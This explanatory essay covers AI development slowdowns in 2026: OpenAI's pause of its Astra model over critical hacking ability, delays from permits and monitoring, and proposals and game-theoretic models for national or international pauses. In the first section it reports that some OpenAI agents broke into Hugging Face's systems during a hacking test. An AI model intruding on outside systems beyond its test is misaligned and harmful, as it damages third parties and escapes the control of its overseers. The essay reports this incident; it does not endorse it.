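OpenAI's own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, set levels of dangerous ability and the protections each one requires. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under its rules, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

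Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI also paused some training for a different reason. Some of its agents, not including Astra, had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, which halted some of Astra's training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's statement of 18 August, describes "great cost and delays to frontier research".

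OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while it tested behaviour and safeguards on smaller runs. It reported in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it had restarted the largest run on 28 August. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the delay may have affected later models more than the first. Some smaller experiments were still on hold.

By then OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical level. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), with paying customers to follow within days. The most advanced hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of testers, as Forlini had reported two days earlier (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the general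 version would check code for flaws and help repair them but refuse to write a working exploit.

The new safeguards also require continuous monitoring, which OpenAI estimates uses about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. If all of a laboratory's work were monitored, this would set the laboratory back by about 25 days, assuming effective compute grows fourteenfold a year. The actual delay must be shorter because much of the work doesn't need this monitoring. Like the loss of chips in China, it would be a one-time setback unless monitoring takes a growing share of compute.

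### How the delays compare with the usual wait

Leading companies now release major models two or three months apart. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That was 84 days after Fable 5. At OpenAI, 64 days passed between the release of GPT-5.5 and the preview of GPT-5.6, and another 69 days passed before the release of Astra.

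| Delay | Who waited | Length | Share of the company's release interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 withdrawn | All customers | 19 days | 23% of the 84 days to Fable 5.1 |
| Mythos 5 withdrawn | The first US organisations to regain access | 14 days | 17% of the same 84 days |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Customers outside the approved group | 13 days | 20% of the 64 days since GPT-5.5 |
| Pause in reinforcement learning | OpenAI's researchers | About 14 days | 20% of the 69 days between GPT-5.6 and Astra |

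These delays were noticeable to customers but short compared with the four to seven months by which open models trail the frontier. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 131 days, a full two-week delay at the frontier makes that length only about 7% shorter on any given date.

OpenAI's interval grew by only five days despite the pause. The pause's actual effect on Astra's release date is unclear, because nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have released Astra, and two intervals are too few to show what is normal. Other laboratories were free to continue, so the pause probably delayed the frontier as a whole less than it delayed OpenAI.

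### Permits and electricity

Data centres need land, building permits and a lot of electricity, and local authorities or grid operators can hold up any of these. Around the start of September 2026, Fortune reported that Google had been told to halt work on data centres in Finland after an estimated 250,000 trees were cleared before an environmental review was finished. In Ireland, the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin from 2022, which, like the halt in Finland, was unrelated to AI safety.

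A delay at one site rarely stops a leading developer, which can build elsewhere, as companies shut out of Dublin could, or generate its own power. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI got the first part of its Colossus data centre in Memphis running in 122 days, using gas turbines on site to supplement a grid connection that was too small.

A developer can also rent more of the computers that already exist. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that much of the world's supply still goes to other users. Because their revenue is growing quickly, OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid those users and expand faster than the total supply grows. If permits held up a tenth of the new data centres planned for a year, smaller AI companies and ordinary cloud customers would probably feel the shortage first.

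If all new data centres opened six months late, developers would have half the compute they had planned for on any given date, because training compute at the frontier grows about fourfold a year. This would set the frontier back by about three months if algorithms kept improving as before, or by about six if the lack of chips delayed experiments on algorithms by just as long.

A fixed delay would postpone every later model by the same amount, but growth would then continue at its old rate. The growth of compute would halve only if the wait kept getting longer, so that each year's planned expansion took two years to build. Crowded grids could have that effect if operators kept receiving applications for new connections faster than they could build them.

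Delays like these will matter more as the leading laboratories take a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the laboratories' growth may depend much more directly on how quickly the world produces compute. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so they would struggle to build much faster. Once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer outbid other users for spare chips, a slow grid connection will delay their next models too.

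## Whether a slowdown by one country or by two could hold

A crowded American power grid delays American developers but not Chinese ones. A law that only one country passes has the same limit, so people who want to slow AI on purpose have to work out how far one country can go alone and what it would need from others. Their proposals range from a short wait between models to a halt that could last decades.

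### What the proposals would slow

The mildest proposal is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. They argued that no company or country can slow development alone. Building these tools would not slow development at first, but a later agreement to do so would be hard to check without them.

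On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has started with its own 14-day wait and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

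The wait would slow research only to the extent that each new model speeds it up. Suppose AI's help doubles the speed of research every year, which is somewhat faster than METR's estimate for Anthropic implies. A company whose newest research assistant is 60 to 90 days old then does research 11 to 16% more slowly than it could. Anthropic's 14-day wait slows it by less than 3%.

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of AI development, has a much more ambitious proposal called Plan A. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers work in the open. For the United States alone, the group's *How to pace the US frontier*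 suggests that companies could have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

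### Who benefits from the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term means that companies get rules written to suit themselves, often rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Amodei had written in September that Anthropic kept asking for regulation even when people accused it of this.

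OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, is asking for limits too. An Axios column reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) describes a memo that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on the same day as Amodei's essay. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. OpenAI would have little reason to want a law that locked in Anthropic's lead, although both companies could gain from rules that keep newcomers out.

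The charge has some merit for audits and embedded evaluators, which take up a larger share of a small company's budget. It is weaker for the waiting period, which most hurts the companies whose newest models are most useful for research.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The November plan answers part of this criticism, because Amodei now wants the requirements in law and suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases. Congress may be more willing to pass such a law after January, when Democrats take control of both houses. However, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles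 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thinks the White House may be unreceptive.

### How long one country could hold back

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, roughly the size of the American lead. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, thinks it could take longer, because a follower learns from the leader and would have less and less left to learn from one that had stopped.

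Gan's model expresses this in one equation. Let F be the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The follower's speed is

dF_B/dt = a(t) + δ × (F − F_B)

The term a(t) is the follower's own research, which speeds up as the follower gets more compute and better AI to help. The second term is diffusion, meaning everything the follower picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month, so it shrinks as the gap narrows and is zero once the follower has caught up.

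A simplified version with constant a can be solved by hand. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and δ is 13.2% a month. The follower starts at 16.6 points a month and would close the gap in six months if it kept that speed. But after six months it is still 31 points behind and has slowed to 7.5 points a month, because most of its progress came from the leader, which has stopped advancing. It catches up after 12 months.

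In Gan's full version, the follower also starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. It gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. Gan took the six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project, which had chosen them by judgement rather than measurement, and then solved for the amount of diffusion that would make both true. So the model explains why catching up might take longer than the lead suggests, but it cannot show that it would take a year. In the simplified version, if the lead were four months and catching up still took 12, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress. With an eight-month lead, it would have to supply 58%.

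One episode roughly fits the 12 months. The best publicly available models did not advance for about a year after GPT-4, and it took 14 months for a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4. But American laboratories continued their research during that year, and Chinese developers had far less experience than they have now.

Gan seems to assume too little research by the follower, only as much as the leader could do with 1.7% of its own compute. Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 14%, so Chinese developers probably have much more than 1.7% of the leader's compute. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute falls between two of Gan's other cases, in which catching up takes 7.6 and 9.1 months.

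In the extreme case, a follower that has as much compute as the leader, and learns nothing from it, catches up in 4.4 months. That is less than its six-month lag because compute keeps growing, so the follower repeats the leader's progress with more chips than the leader had at the time. The disagreement between Gan's 12 months and the six months of Scher and colleagues is therefore mostly about how much Chinese developers depend on American ones, and we cannot determine that from the record of steady lags.

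A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the simplified version, it stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. With Gan's numbers, that takes less than 1% of the leader's compute. The lead would still shrink, leaving less time to react if something goes wrong.

Chip controls and secrecy would delay the follower only a little. In the full model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion, for example through better security or less distillation, lengthens it to 14.9. Diffusion matters this much only because Gan assumed a follower that depends on it.

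### When slowing down alone backfires

Gan also simulated rules that one country imposes on itself while a rival races. Gan started from another AI Futures Project judgement, that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. When two countries race, the chance that either causes a catastrophe is 80%.

| Rule in the leading country | Chance of catastrophe if danger ends when one country finishes | Chance if the other country carries on |
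|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Research may use only models some months old | 87% | 97% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The rule in the second row matches the shares the AI Futures Project suggested, and the one in the third resembles Amodei's waiting period. A waiting period raises the danger in the middle column because it slows the leader most near the end, when AI contributes most to research and is most dangerous. The follower can then catch up, with equally powerful systems and worse safety.

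This is a fair warning about the timing of a delay, but weak evidence against Amodei's plan. In the right-hand column, where the first country to finish does not make the second one safe, the delay slightly lowers the danger. Gan's result depends on what the winner would do, which nobody knows.

### Why an agreed pause weakens with time

If both countries stop, neither falls behind the other, and both can continue safety research. But either might advance in secret. An agreement holds only if each country would discover the other's secret work, and could restart its own programme, before losing its competitive position.

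A pause gets harder to hold every month. The gap in capability stays the same, but Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips, so that compute doubles every six months and a secret programme that starts later runs faster. If the follower started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it started after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

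To find out when the agreement stops being worthwhile, Gan gives each country's survival a value of 1 and full control over the future of AI a value of 4. Two countries that cooperate or race expect to share control equally. Each outcome also has a risk of catastrophe and a cost:

- Both keep the pause: (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Both race: (1 − 0.4) × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- One advances secretly and gets away with it: (1 − 0.2) × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

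Cheating is worth 3.2 to a country if the other side doesn't notice. If the other side notices in time, it restarts, and the cheater ends up in a race worth 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because its expected value (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then about 2.5, the same as keeping to the slowdown.

Inspectors have to reach that 32% before the cheating country catches up. The less time they have, the more monitoring they need each month, and the more it costs. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan chose, monitoring would cost more than 1.5 once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

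Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and describes the date as a consequence of the chosen inputs, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. Changing the inputs moves it a long way:

| Change | Last month in which both countries gain by cooperating |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
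| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never starts |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | The agreement never starts |

Shared safety research makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by breaking it. Cheaper monitoring matters most when the follower is close to the leader. If monitoring cost half its original amount, even a follower with as much compute as the leader could be part of an agreement, at least at first.

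Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months, far beyond any date in the table. The most direct remedy would be to stop installing chips, because in this model the follower's catch-up time shrinks only as compute grows. Inspections would also help, because they would limit a cheating country to the chips it had hidden, whereas Gan assumes it can use its whole research programme. In the simplified version of the model, a secret programme with a quarter of the follower's chips would need about 16 months to catch up instead of 12.

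A 32% chance of detection may also be too low for a government, because more than two out of three attempts to cheat would succeed. To catch nine in ten attempts, the countries would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is over three times the most that either would accept in this example.

### Whether cheating would be tempting at all

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, doubts that the temptation has to be so strong. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence, where the chance of extinction is 50% if one rushes ahead alone and 10% if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to go slowly may then prefer to go slowly too, because rushing is so likely to kill everyone, including its own people.

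With Carlsmith's 50% risk in Gan's formula, a successful secret advance is worth (1 − 0.5) × 5 − 0.8 = 1.7, less than the 2.5 from keeping the pause, so neither country would want to cheat even without inspectors. Governments need monitoring to deter each other only if the risk is below 34%. At higher risks, they mainly need to convince each other that they both believe in the danger.

Carlsmith warns that one of the two governments may not believe the risk is real. Such a government would rush ahead regardless of what its rival did, and might never want an agreement. Better evidence about how dangerous advanced AI is could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections.

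Very high risks can also keep an agreement from holding. If a race would almost certainly end in disaster, the country that discovers cheating may prefer to do nothing, so its threat to restart deters nobody. When Gan used the 80% risk from the simulation, the agreement could not hold until about six months of safety research had made a race more survivable, and it stopped holding after 10.4 months.

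### An outsider with a tenth of the compute

Two countries that keep their word still have to worry about everybody else. Suppose all the leading developers pause, while an outsider with a tenth of their compute continues. It starts with the same methods, so it needs methods ten times as efficient to train an equally capable model. If methods improve threefold a year, the time t it needs is given by

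3^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 3 = 2.1 years

Carlsmith does the same calculation with a slightly slower rate, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. He finds that an outsider with a tenth of the compute would need a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. The halving time he uses could be anywhere from five to 14 months, so the better-equipped outsider could need between 1.4 and 3.9 years. Scher and colleagues also expect that a pact between only the United States and China would last a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up.

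If the outsider kept buying chips and its compute doubled every year, the wait would fall to about 15 months. AI that does research could also shorten the wait. If it doubled the speed at which methods improve, to ninefold a year, the outsider would need just over a year with the chips it already had.

But threefold a year is what a whole industry has achieved, with enormous budgets for experiments and thousands of researchers. An outsider working in secret, with few new papers to read, would probably be slower, and at 1.5-fold a year it would need almost six years. Carlsmith likewise expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, especially if the pause reduces the compute available for experiments.

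Better methods would also make the draft treaty's limits less effective, as they do with any fixed threshold. If governments cut the ceiling of 10^24 operations by two-thirds every year to keep up, in a little over four years it would reach 10^22, the level below which the draft requires no monitoring. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training.

### Checking chips, data centres and research

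Newly made chips are the easiest to check, because so few companies make the most advanced ones that inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. Under the draft treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent computing power in other chips, outside a monitored facility.

Chips that people already own are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would look for them using sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence work, surprise inspections and data on electricity use. Estimates of how many chips smugglers have brought into China vary widely, which shows how hard such a search would be. A country that hid a few per cent of its chips could still run a serious programme, since DeepSeek trained V3 on only about 2,000 chips.

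Inspectors then have to tell whether the chips in a data centre are training a model or running an existing one, which the draft treaty allows. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access, and later rely on tamper-resistant devices in the chips, which engineers still have to develop. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell from ordinary use, because the model spends much of its training answering questions, as it does for customers. Inspectors would have to detect it, since all of GLM-5.3's improvement in hacking came from post-training.

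Research is the hardest part to check, because it needs no special building and an important idea can be stated in a sentence. Peter Barnett, who wrote the draft treaty with three others, had found that about half of the training innovations he studied would have been possible with eight H100s, half the number the treaty would let anyone own without monitoring. Scher and colleagues would rely on legal bans, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

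Carlsmith thinks a determined government could enforce such a ban at home, as governments already do with some research on chemical and biological weapons. Enforcing it in a rival country would be harder, because the United States might be confident that China was not building new data centres and still not know whether a secret team was using hidden chips to develop better methods. He adds that the surveillance needed to be sure of this, even within one country, would be frightening.

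Openness would make cheating easier to detect, but it could also help those who cheat. Under the AI Futures Project's plan for American companies, auditors would check that companies had published all the code and results from their safety compute, rather than judge whether each project was really about safety. If some of that published work also made models more capable, a secret programme could use it.

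The same problem arises when a country wants to end its pause. Within one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator that does not compete with it, but an international body would need staff from rival countries. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that any secret it showed them would reach China immediately. A pause with no process for approving the next model would avoid this problem, but he thinks fewer countries would join.

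Despite these problems, he thinks a large group of countries could use controls on compute to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, provided the limits became stricter as methods improved. He is much less confident that this could work for decades. The United States and China have so far taken only a few first steps, including a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
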